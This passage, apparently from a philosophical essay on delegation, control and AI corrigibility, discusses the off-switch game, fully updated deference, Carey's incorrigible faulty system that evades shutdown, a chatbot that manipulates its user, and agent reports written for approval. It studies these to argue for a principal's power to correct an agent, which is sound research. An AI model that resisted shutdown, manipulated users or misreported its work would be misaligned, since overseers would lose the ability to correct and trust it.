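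On the difference-making account, then, Hitler controlled the direction of policy but not every measure taken in its name. He knew that others were acting on what they believed he wanted, and roughly what they would do. Historians have argued about how powerful this made him. Hans Mommsen called him in some respects a weak dictator, because so many initiatives came from below, while others stressed his long-held aims. Kershaw tried to explain how such initiatives could serve those aims. Specifying which outcome Hitler is supposed to have controlled can settle part of the disagreement.

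His responsibility went beyond this control. He rewarded extreme interpretations of his wishes and told his subordinates that he wouldn't ask how they had carried them out. If he didn't know about a particular atrocity, he had helped to keep himself ignorant, and he could foresee atrocities of that kind. He also authorised some crimes directly, including the killing of disabled patients. None of this reduces the responsibility of the subordinates who guessed at his wishes. They chose to act on wishes they knew were criminal, and sometimes on wishes they had partly made up.

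### When is it rational to delegate?

Ines has to decide whether to use a delegate before she can be certain what he is like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) works out when she should use him, given her beliefs about how accurate his beliefs are, how close his values are to hers, and what options are available to him (his "reach").

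One of their examples shows how a difference in values can outweigh a delegate's better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice gets the contents if it is opened. Her expected payoff from opening it is 2, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it. If she lets Bob decide, he first learns one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut whenever −5 and 3 were the remaining possibilities, and his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But suppose that opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal probability. He then sometimes opens it when she would want it shut, or leaves it shut when she would want it open, and her average falls to 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she would get by deciding for herself.

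According to the main theorem, Alice should be willing to let Bob make every decision only if two conditions would hold once she learned exactly what he believes and values. He must prefer one act to another whenever she does, and whenever he thinks one claim more likely than another, she must be at least as confident in the first as in the second. The theorem assumes that both maximise expected value, that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is sufficiently rich. Real people and AI systems often don't reason this way, but Herrmann and colleagues expect delegation to be harder when they don't.

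The principal needs to know much less to delegate a limited class of decisions. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will have to accept or refuse a bet on it. Bob always says 60% or 40%, but he is underconfident: it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. Alice should let him decide, whatever the price of the bet, although she would sometimes disagree with him. If a bet that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents, he will refuse it even after saying 60%, while she would accept it if she had heard him say that. Letting him decide is still no worse than deciding without his information.

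The delegate's reach, meaning the options available to the delegate, can matter even more. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and Bob has access to those three plus two more worth 2.5 and 5. Both open any box that isn't expected to lose money. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect about 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob, so she should use him even if he charges her 1. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, for example if the delegate is a capable AI system with harmful options that Alice lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation.

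Herrmann and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Alice should delegate even to someone who tries to give her as little as possible, provided that his worst option is better than her best. Similarly, if the only sale open to Ines has nothing worth more than 2 to her, and a dealer can enter a private sale where every lot is worth at least 5, she should let him buy for her even if he ignores her wishes completely. She would still have no control over which lot she got.

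Even the theorem's strict condition wouldn't guarantee control, because Ines could rationally let the Tom who merely shares her taste make every decision. If her taste might change, she would also have to consider how likely a change was and how much she would lose before replacing him. A nervous beginner, by contrast, might buy exactly what she wanted from what was available to him but never get into a private sale. She would control what he bought, but she might still do better with the dealer.

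## Must the principal be able to correct the delegate?

In the known-preference case, Ines has given no instruction about the drawing, but presumably she could. If she rang the saleroom and told Tom to stop bidding, he would stop. Suppose instead that he knows her wishes just as well and acts on them just as faithfully, but nothing she says once the sale has begun will change what he does. She still gets the same drawing, but whether she has the same control depends on whether control includes a power of correction, a standing ability to countermand, redirect or stop the delegate.

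### New instructions in the law of agency

American law formally requires that the principal be able to correct the delegate. The right of control in the Restatement's definition of agency is mainly a right to give new instructions while the work is under way. This right distinguishes Tom from the craftsman who makes Ines's frames. If she orders an oak frame and then decides she wants walnut, she has to renegotiate with the craftsman, whereas Tom has to follow any lawful change of instruction. She can also end Tom's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, though she may owe him damages for breaking the promise. A change takes effect only when he has notice of it, so a message to a phone he has switched off won't stop the purchase.

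The Restatement's commentary says that a principal like Ines keeps the right of control even if she never uses it or is far away. It also accepts that she may have no say over how the delegate spends his time or exercises professional judgement.

The right is compatible with acting on known preferences because the legal test is what the delegate reasonably believes when he acts. Before Ines rings, Tom may reasonably believe from what he knows of her taste that she wants him to buy the drawing. Once she has told him not to, he can no longer reasonably believe that, however much he thinks she would enjoy it.

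Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, has argued that loyalty should also govern how a delegate interprets instructions. He should read them in light of what he knows about the principal's aims, and he may not exploit an ambiguity for his own benefit. If Ines tells Tom to buy "the heron" and the sale includes both a drawing of a heron and a stuffed one, he may not choose the stuffed one just because his cousin is selling it. He has discretion, but only to pursue her purposes. A delegate who exceeds his authority may have to pay the difference. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a delegate who spends $150 when his limit was $100 and becomes liable for the other $50.

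The same article warns against treating software as an agent in the legal sense. A human delegate agrees to act under the principal's control and faces penalties if he misbehaves, but a program does neither. The company that runs the program may also influence it. For example, a shopping program might find the same item at $425 and $450 and choose the higher price because the company has a deal with the seller. The user could cancel the purchase if she knew about the lower price, but she may never find out. *Governing AI Agents* also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that decide very quickly and in ways people can't interpret.

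A user who can stop and redirect a program can correct it, whatever the law calls their relationship. But the program has no duty to obey her, so her power to correct it depends on how its designers built it. They could build it to follow her instructions, or to do what it calculates she wants and follow her instructions only when doing so seems useful.

### Why ask someone whose wishes you already know?

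If Tom really knows what Ines wants, it is not obvious why he should listen to her. He learns nothing from an instruction that matches her preference. If an instruction conflicts with her preference, she has made a mistake, and obeying it would give her something she doesn't want.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made this reasoning precise in *The Off-Switch Game* for a robot with an off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, without consulting her; tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

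A perfectly rational human lets the robot act only when the action is good for her, so waiting for her decision is never worse than acting without it. Waiting is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad for her. The robot waits only because her decision carries information about what she wants, not because it values obedience. The chance that lightning might hit the switch would give it no reason to wait, because a lightning strike carries no such information.

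Suppose that, by Tom's estimate, a purchase is worth 10 to Ines with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. If he asks her and she never makes mistakes, she will approve it only when it is worth 10:

$$\text{acting: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \qquad\qquad \text{asking: } 10p$$

At $p = 0.7$, acting yields 4 and asking yields 7. At $p = 0.99$, acting yields 9.8 and asking yields 9.9, so if the call would lose her more than 0.1, perhaps because Tom might miss a bid, he should buy the lot without asking.

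Now suppose Ines gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the purchase is good or bad. Asking then yields

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

When $p$ is above one half, $e$ must be below $1-p$ for asking to be better than acting, which means Ines must be less likely than Tom to be wrong about her own wishes. Her error rate must be below 30% if he is 70% sure, and below 1% if he is 99% sure.

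This arithmetic is not Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how quickly the chance that she approves rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the robot thought best. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain about the action and her decisions follow her interests closely, and less if it is confident and expects her to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

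A robot that is certain how much an action is worth will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes appropriate, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler riding alone to preschool switch it off. They also found that designers can't just make a robot very unsure of everything to secure deference, because the robot then has trouble picking a good action to propose. The resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

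### When each knows something the other doesn't

Knowing someone's preferences is not enough to be certain what an action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a human may have crucial information that the robot lacks. Tom may know exactly how much Ines likes the drawing but not that she has just heard it was stolen. She then has good reason to stop him, and he has good reason to listen.

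But Tom also has information that Ines lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when both sides have private information. In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code is of the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

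| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Even though the assistant shares the human's aims and the human makes no mistakes, it is best for both of them if the assistant sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

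The assistant can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the human more makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. Giving Ines better information about the sale may therefore help her without making Tom more willing to consult her. However, if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So if Tom can describe the whole situation to Ines over the phone, this argument gives him no reason to leave her out.

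### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it can learn something from the human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that it will stop deferring once it has learned what it can, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot can foresee that it will know enough to act alone, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, study that source and then decide for itself.

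The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. Similarly, Tom might wonder whether Ines prefers landscapes or portraits when she wants to stop buying art. If she told him to put down a landscape, he would take it as evidence that she prefers portraits.

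Defenders of the approach can reply that such an AI has gone wrong because the possibilities it considers don't include the truth about what people want. If they did, and the AI interpreted the evidence correctly, it would be right about what people want by the time it stopped deferring, and switching it off would be a mistake by their own standards. This seems correct but doesn't help much, because a delegate who has left out the truth can't tell this from his own estimates, and that is when a principal most needs to correct him.

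In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated delegates who make this mistake. At each step, a human orders one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and her preferences are weights on those features, but she often orders an action that isn't the best one for her. One robot always obeys. Another estimates her weights from the orders she has given and takes the action that scores highest on that estimate. The estimating robot does better, which it can only do by disobeying some of her orders. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

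That holds if the robot knows which features matter. When Milli and colleagues gave it extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. When they left out relevant features, it disobeyed too much and could do worse than if it had always obeyed. Suppose Ines cares who owned a work before, but Tom has never considered that a collector might. Many of her instructions will look like mistakes to him, and he will overrule them.

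Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first ten orders and calculate, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had known nothing else about the human. A robot whose model of the human's preferences includes the right features nearly always would have. If the robot often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better when features were missing and no worse otherwise. A delegate who finds his principal's instructions strange should therefore first consider that he may have misunderstood her.

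The check assumes that the rest of the robot works. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a system that may have a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the off-switch game.) The system can take a safe action worth 1 to a human, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. In one system out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the system assigns the bad outcome a value of 54.

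In 5% of cases, the faulty system takes the risky action when it is worth −50, whatever the human tells it. This lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the system does her more harm than good overall. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates no benefit from following it. But if the programmers have hard-coded shutdown, so that the system stops on command whatever it calculates, she can order the safe action and stop the system if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9.

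Carey shows that even this protection can fail, because the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the human could stop it if it can, and the loss then returns. Programmers might reward the system for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a system that works correctly shut itself down. If they match the reward to what the system would otherwise expect to get, it may still evade shutdown for even a slight gain.

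If Ines's delegate weighs her corrections against his own estimate of her wishes, he can't correct a serious mistake in that estimate, so she needs him to stop because she told him to.

Even a delegate who makes no errors may be unable to learn enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what an assistant can infer from someone's behaviour, and connects it with resistance to correction. Suppose Tom thinks Ines is equally likely to collect drawings or anything by a certain artist. At a sale with one drawing and one print, both by that artist, he sees her buy the drawing. If she collects drawings, she was certain to buy it. If she collects the artist's work, she was equally likely to buy the print. So Tom should now think it two-thirds likely that she collects drawings, however rationally she chose. She could tell him more by buying something that makes sense on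 only one of the two hypotheses, but an instruction would be quicker.

### Would the principal want to stay in control?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, is more optimistic. People have preferences about how others act for them as well as about results, and most want to remain in control. A delegate who acts on all of Ines's current preferences will therefore let her correct him, because she wants to be able to. If she is unhappy with how he takes correction, he has misread her preferences. On this view, a delegate who knows what his principal wants needs no separate rule of obedience.

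The off-switch game leaves out this kind of preference, since its payoffs depend only on whether the action takes place. We can add it to the earlier example. Let $s$ be the stakes, so that the purchase is worth either $s$ or $-s$, and suppose Ines values having the last word at $v$. Tom should now ask her if

$$e < 1 - p + \frac{v}{s}$$

With stakes of 10 and $v = 1$, if Tom is 99% sure, he should ask as long as her error rate is below 11%, rather than 1%. This large difference supports Christiano. But if the stakes rise to 1,000 with the same $v$, the limit falls to 1.1%. Her wish to be in control would then protect her least when the stakes were highest. She may care more about control over important decisions, which would raise $v$, but Tom would still be weighing her veto against other things she wants.

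The reply also makes her power to correct Tom depend on another of his beliefs about her. He may be wrong about how much she wants to stay in control, just as he may be wrong about the drawing. Christiano answers that a delegate doesn't have to get this exactly right. One who roughly understands that people want to be able to correct him will let them improve his understanding, and will become more correctable over time. This is plausible if his mistakes are small and unrelated to one another. A delegate who knows nothing about art can still know that Ines would hate it if he ignored her calls. It is less convincing if he is wrong about her wish for control itself, or if he can change that wish, as in the shaped-taste case.

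Some principals don't want control. Suppose Ines tells Tom never to bother her about purchases, and means it. He does what she wants by buying things without asking her, but if she later calls to stop a purchase, his reasons for listening depend on whether he thinks she has changed her mind. Under American law, she could still stop him, because a promise not to interfere isn't enough to take away a principal's power to do so. On Christiano's argument, she has that power only as long as she wants it, or Tom believes that she does.

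### If she changed her mind

AI researchers use the word "corrigibility" for an agent's acceptance of correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an agent that lacks it to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to keep his employer from firing him. Such an employee might do excellent work, so corrigibility isn't the same as doing what the principal wants.

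Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define the difference formally. A delegate can stop when he should either by following the principal's informed instructions or by knowing what she wants without instructions. They call following her instructions "shutdown instructability", and it has three parts:

- Obedience: if she asks him to stop, he stops.
- Vigilance: he ensures that she asks him to stop whenever, on the information she has, stopping would be better for her.
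- Caution: stopping him never leaves her, on average, worse off than a neutral level.

Vigilance excludes a delegate who obeys every order but hides facts that would give the principal reason to issue one. Caution excludes a delegate who makes himself indispensable. If Tom keeps the gallery's only records in his head, Ines may need him too much to dismiss him, even though he would leave as soon as she asked.

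Carey and Everitt call the other route "shutdown alignment". It requires only that the delegate stop whenever stopping would be better for the principal, whatever she tells him to do. A delegate who is uncertain about her values can often do this only by making sure she gives the right instruction and then following it. Carey and Everitt prove this under certain conditions, including that he doesn't stop every time. As he becomes more certain about her values, he needs her instructions less.

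Carey and Everitt test whether the principal is in control by asking what would happen if she changed her mind. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into saying the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops exactly when she would like it to, so it is perfectly aligned in their sense. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0. They call a delegate "non-obstructive" if, even after such changes, he never leaves her worse off than stopping him would. The chatbot fails this test, so alignment alone doesn't make a delegate non-obstructive. They prove that a delegate is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the principal vigilant if and only if he is obedient and ensures her vigilance.

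Their proof covers very broad changes in what the principal wants. If Tom could detect every such change without being told, he would follow the new preference, including a new wish to be obeyed. The chatbot fails because it responds only to some of what its user might want. The proof doesn't refute Christiano, but it does show that his reply requires a delegate who is sensitive to every relevant change, whereas an obedient delegate only has to hear the principal, provided she knows enough to speak up.

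It is still difficult to build a system that accepts correction and is good at its job. The method that Carey and Everitt prove sound requires the system to understand vigilance and caution, which depend on what the human really values. If the designers could specify those values exactly, they would have much less need for correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that any goal that can be made corrigible can be turned into a corrigible version with no loss of performance. The system predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent a change to its goals without giving anything up. It then receives that amount if it accepts the change, so it should have nothing to gain by resisting. This resembles the matched reward that Carey found fragile, although the newer proposal also covers other systems that the first one creates. The claim is about goals with a certain structure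 and does not address whether training would give a system such a goal.

### Is an unused power part of control?

Suppose Tom buys for Ines for ten years and she never corrects him. On one view, her power to correct him contributed nothing to her control. It would have protected her if he had been wrong about her wishes, but he never was. Her preferences determined what he bought, and he would have followed them if they had been different.

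Sen's unconscious patient seems to support this view, because her convictions determine her treatment even though she can't correct the person who decides for her. The traditional common law was stricter. It ended a delegate's authority when the principal lost the ability to decide, and legislatures had to create durable powers of attorney so that people could arrange otherwise. Sen's patient shows that someone's preferences can control a particular decision even when she can't correct the delegate, but only as far as those preferences already settle it.

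Ines's preferences leave many things unsettled, such as whether to buy the drawing or save for the roof. If she calls Tom to say that the roof comes first, she may be making that decision rather than correcting a mistake of his. Tom can't make it for her just by reading her preferences, and if he ignores her call, he takes the decision away from her. In such cases, her power to instruct him is part of her control, rather than a safeguard against his mistakes.

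This holds even if she never uses it. Indirect control already depends on what Tom would have done if Ines had preferred the bronze, although she never did, so it would be inconsistent to ignore whether he would have stopped if she had told him to. Carey and Everitt define a weaker form of obedience, on which a delegate only has to follow the stop requests he actually receives. If Tom had thrown away his phone, he could meet that standard for ten years because no requests would reach him.

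The power to correct a delegate is therefore part of controlling him, but a principal can control some of his actions without it. If he follows Ines's preference for the drawing, she controls that purchase even if she cannot phone the saleroom. If no instruction could ever reach him or change what he does, she controls only what her preferences already settle and he can detect, and he controls the rest. Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. A correction that takes a minute gives her more control than one that takes a year. Under virtual control, her only control is the power to intervene if the results stop suiting her.

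If she tells Tom to stop when the price is absurdly low, he can still point that out and ask whether she is sure, but if she says yes, he has to stop. If he didn't have to, he would defer only when he expected her to be right, and her power would depend on his opinion of her, much as it depended on his goodwill in the republican objection. The toddler in the self-driving car isn't a counterexample, because the car is acting for the child's parents, and they are the ones who should be able to stop it.

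## What do these conditions require of oversight of automated agents?

Ines can phone the saleroom because Tom attends one sale at a time and she knows when it starts. The head of the research group has no such set moment to step in, because her email program handles dozens of items an hour. Her power to stop it is of little use unless she can tell when to use it. Most arrangements for human oversight of AI are designed for systems that reach an identifiable point at which a person can intervene.

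### Why checking every act or the weekly total fails

Approving each message would take up the time the head of the group wanted to save, and it probably wouldn't work for long. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of an automated process into planning the work, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well over time, because attention drifts and people get used to warning signs. Baum and colleagues conclude that the supervisor of a highly autonomous program has to do most of her work before it starts and after it finishes.

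She could look at totals instead. Suppose the program answers 200 meeting requests in a week and declines 40 of them, which seems reasonable for a busy person. But it might have declined 24 of the 40 requests from students and only 16 of the 160 from everybody else. Students would then have been six times as likely to be turned away, which she can't see from the total. Even if she thinks to sort the refusals by sender on Friday, the students it turned away have already gone a week without supervision.

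Some damage is also harder to undo than a missed meeting. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the program forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a correspondent has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen messages, confidential work is circulating more widely than the head of the group would have allowed, and she can't retrieve it.

### Writing down the reasons in advance

Baum and colleagues therefore propose what they call anticipatory oversight, in which the principal sets the conditions for the program's work before it acts. She writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the email program, which they call the secretary agent, these might include:

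- Purposes: keep her diary workable, and put supervision ahead of interviews when they clash.
- Authorisation boundaries: the program may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but it may not send anyone an unpublished manuscript.
- Considerations: she is committed to her students, and her institution expects confidentiality. The program uses these to judge cases that the boundaries don't settle.
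- Escalation triggers: the program stops and asks her if a case is new, if the stakes are high, if it is unsure, or if its refusals start to fall mainly on one group.

The considerations come closest to known preferences, because they describe what she cares about without specifying what the program should do in each case. They differ from fixed rules because they have exceptions that nobody could list beforehand. For example, her permission to decline journalists lapses if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. So Baum and colleagues want software that lets a principal express reasons that further facts may outweigh, not just a closed list of rules.

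A human secretary would learn much of this from training, colleagues and talking to the principal. Baum and colleagues think an AI program has no reliable equivalent, so the principal has to state it explicitly. That may underrate current language models, which can discuss a policy at length, though a program that agrees in conversation that students matter won't necessarily treat them differently afterwards.

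No principal could write a complete agenda at the first attempt, so Baum and colleagues make the writing part of a cycle. In the specification phase, the principal drafts the agenda and perhaps tests it on simulated messages. In the runtime phase, the program acts. In the inspection phase, she reads what it did, looks for patterns across many decisions and revises the agenda. She might do this at the end of each working day, and more thoroughly when she takes on a new role. After reading a week of refusals, she might realize that she never wrote down how much supervision matters to her. Other people, such as a student who has had three meetings declined, can also point out things she overlooked.

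For this to work, the principal must be able to express her reasons in the software, read its records, and revise the agenda quickly enough to affect what the program does next. Even a million justifications would not help her if only machines could read them. These requirements largely match the conditions for Ines's control over Tom.

However, the agenda can become outdated when its author changes her mind. If the head of the group decides on Monday to give no more interviews but doesn't revise the agenda until Friday, the program will act on her old preference for four days, much as Tom does in the old-habit case. Escalation triggers shorten the delay only if something in the messages prompts the program to ask her. So anticipatory oversight gives her control over the program's general conduct, with a delay that depends on how often she inspects and revises.

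### When the cycle fails, who has to answer?

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the cycle can fail. All four could produce the same pattern of declined students, but they need different repairs.

| Failure | How it might happen | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that supervision comes first. | The principal |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software turned it into a rigid rule that lost her exceptions. | The provider of the software |
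| Compliance | The software holds her agenda correctly, but the program declines the students anyway. | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody read the records, or nobody could have. | The principal if she didn't bother, the provider if the records were unreadable |

The principal and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that more responsibility for one party need not mean less for the other. They expect their scheme to produce too many people who owe an explanation, which they think is an easier problem than having none.

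They also hold that somebody owes an explanation even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the head of the group wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the records conscientiously, but the program still exposed a colleague's confidential draft through a kind of exchange that nothing in the records had suggested. She isn't to blame, but her colleague may still demand that she explain what happened. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, developed earlier. The word "strict" comes from law, where people can be liable for some offences without intent or negligence.

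A person answers for what happened by giving reasons. She may justify it by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong and showing that blaming her would still be unfair. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgement, and only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that chance when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that a person can also respond to those reasons earlier, by taking precautions against harms of that type. The head of the group could not have stopped this particular message, but she could have guarded against leaks each time she revised the agenda.

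This reply seems good enough, because an explanation is not much to ask of someone who chose to run the program. But it means that she can be answerable for what the program did without having controlled it, since she owes her colleague an explanation for something she neither foresaw nor could have stopped at the time. An oversight scheme could therefore always provide someone to answer for a program and still let the program do things that nobody wanted.

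Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp made a related proposal in 2023, to shift attention from responsibility gaps to control gaps. As Baum and colleagues understand it, closing a control gap means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, whereas the debate about responsibility gaps concerns finding somebody to blame for harm. Suppose one email program leaks a manuscript every month and its owner always takes responsibility, while another leaks one every ten years and its owner and maker dispute who is at fault. Most researchers would rather have the second program handle their manuscripts.

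The shift seems right for anyone who mainly wants to prevent harm. But it doesn't settle whether a particular principal is in control, because a program can be very safe without following her wishes. If the program declined every request that carried any risk, everybody might find the risk it posed acceptable, but the head of the group would have little say over her own diary.

### Could the paperwork be a substitute for control?

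A principal who follows this method will produce agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions, which Baum and colleagues concede may create an illusion of control. An organisation could fill in all the documents to satisfy a regulator while the program went on as before.

They reply that three features of their scheme make the illusion easier to detect, though none prevents it: a real agenda contains reasons as well as boxes to tick, a real inspection looks at patterns over time, and the principal remains answerable whether or not she went through the formalities. This is a fair reply to the worry about lazy paperwork, but it helps less when the paperwork is sincere. The head of the group may write a thoughtful agenda and find that the program's behaviour fits it, although the program would have behaved the same way under a different agenda. To rule this out, she would have to change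 the agenda and see whether the behaviour changes.

Another objection concerns luck, since one principal's agenda may happen to cover the cases that come up while an equally careful colleague's doesn't. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme moves this luck without removing it. Both principals are answerable however things turn out, and the unlucky one can offer an excuse. That protects her from unfair blame, but only the lucky principal got what she wanted from her program.

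The scheme also takes a lot of effort. Baum and colleagues say that an unsupported principal will fail at it even if the software is sound, and that people affected by a program need recognised standing and resources before they can challenge it. This concession may be more damaging than they suggest. They moved the principal's work away from monitoring because people's vigilance fades, but reading thousands of records is also tedious. They leave for future research how much material overseers can review before losing vigilance, and the answer could decide whether the scheme works.

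Finally, the account covers only a single person supervising one or more systems. It doesn't cover several principals who share a program, institutional principals, or programs that negotiate with one another. Since organisations do a lot of the delegating to AI, this leaves out many important cases.

### Orders without reasons, and reasons written for approval

An agenda helps a program partly because it contains reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls language cybernetic when it is meant to get something done, and epistemic when it is meant to convey understanding. "Pass the salt" is cybernetic and succeeds if the salt arrives. An explanation, such as one of why a proof works, is epistemic, and it succeeds if it fits the facts and the listener can check that it does.

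If a principal gives only an order, the delegate can't tell which departures from it would serve her purpose. Suppose Ines tells Tom to buy lot 12, and the auctioneer withdraws it. If she told him that lot 12 would complete a set of studies, he can look for the missing study elsewhere in the sale. If she gave no reason, he can only guess at a substitute or buy nothing. Lumbroso also cites a review of 23 experiments in which giving people a rationale for a request improved their engagement and performance by a small to moderate amount, but treats this as a parallel, not as evidence about machines.

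The same distinction applies to what the delegate reports back. A program may report that it found two conflicting versions of a file and kept the newer one. Its supervisor can't tell from the report whether it is a true account of what the program did and why, or whether the program produced it because such reports get approved. Lumbroso mentions an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a program that aims only at approval reports to another program, which reports to a person, errors can build up without anyone noticing.

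Having a human make every decision doesn't solve this problem. In Virginia, judges sentencing nonviolent offenders saw a ticked box when a risk assessment recommended an alternative to prison. They could follow or ignore the recommendation, and within the guidelines they did not have to say why. Stevenson and Doleac later found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. The state had counted how often judges complied but had no record of their reasons, so the pattern was found only through a statistical study of many cases. As Lumbroso acknowledges, the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have reduced the disparity, since judges could have made up reasons afterwards.

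Lumbroso proposes that every important decision by a delegate come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. The secretary agent might record that it declined a student because of a funder's deadline that afternoon, and that it would have accepted if the deadline had been a week later. An auditor can then test the record in two steps:

- She gives the record to a reader who took no part in the work, and asks what the program would do if the deadline were a week later.
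- She runs the same program again on the original instructions, once unchanged and once with the later deadline, and compares the results with the reader's prediction.

If the program still declines the student, the deadline may not have been its reason. The auditor should also change something irrelevant, such as the font of the student's email, and check that the decision stays the same. GPT-4.1 would have done badly on such a check in the *CARE-Drive* experiment, where the length allowed for its explanation strongly affected whether it chose to overtake.

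This test is valuable because it checks for dependence, which a record of good decisions can't establish. It applies a version of the tracking condition's two conditionals, and it is easier to use on software than on Tom, who can't attend the same sale twice without remembering the first time. But a failed prediction doesn't show what went wrong. The record may have left out a reason for the choice, the second run may have lacked some context, or the program may be erratic. Even a successful prediction doesn't show that the facts in the record are true. Lumbroso's examples of successful delegation are self-reported cases from a single practitioner, so they illustrate the idea without showing that it improves results.

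### Is a personal assistant under its user's control?

The head of the group at least knows what her program is for. Technology companies are promising assistants that will do almost anything for almost anybody. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, start from four properties that earlier researchers had derived from the tracking and tracing conditions, and turn them into design requirements:

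- The user knows what the assistant ought to do and what it must not do.
- She can understand its course of action and ask about it.
- She or somebody else can observe its decisions and intervene.
- It informs her about the course it is taking and what the consequences will be.

Kuilman and colleagues think nobody can yet apply these conditions, modest as they sound, because so much about the assistants is undecided. To state an assistant's duties, somebody has to decide how far it should favour its user over other people. An assistant that negotiates greedily might get its user a well-paid job with no prospects. If everyone's assistant negotiates greedily, everyone may end up worse off, like the two faithful buyers who bid against each other. An assistant that considers the general welfare avoids this, but its user may then deny responsibility for what it does.

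The requirement that the user understand the assistant conflicts with the aim of getting her better results. An assistant could act on what she wants now or on what she would want with more time and knowledge. The second approach may give better results, but she will find the assistant's choices harder to follow. She may then accept a bad decision because she assumes that the assistant knows best, and her ability to intervene is of little use if she can't recognise a mistake. An assistant that follows her current wishes is easier to understand, but it may keep her in routines that don't serve her well.

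Kuilman and colleagues also ask whose preferences count. Suppose an assistant that serves many people stops offering one user plane tickets because most of the others object to flying. That user doesn't have meaningful control over the assistant, though somebody else may well have it. As with the tracing condition, a company could satisfy the theory with an assistant that often overrules the person using it.

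The power to correct an assistant may also be divided. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, distinguishes an assistant's principal, who can withdraw its authority to act for her, from its owner, who can shut it down. A customer might have the first power while the vendor has the second. This arrangement is harmless as long as the assistant stops acting for the customer when she withdraws its authority. If it doesn't stop, she depends on the vendor to shut it down.

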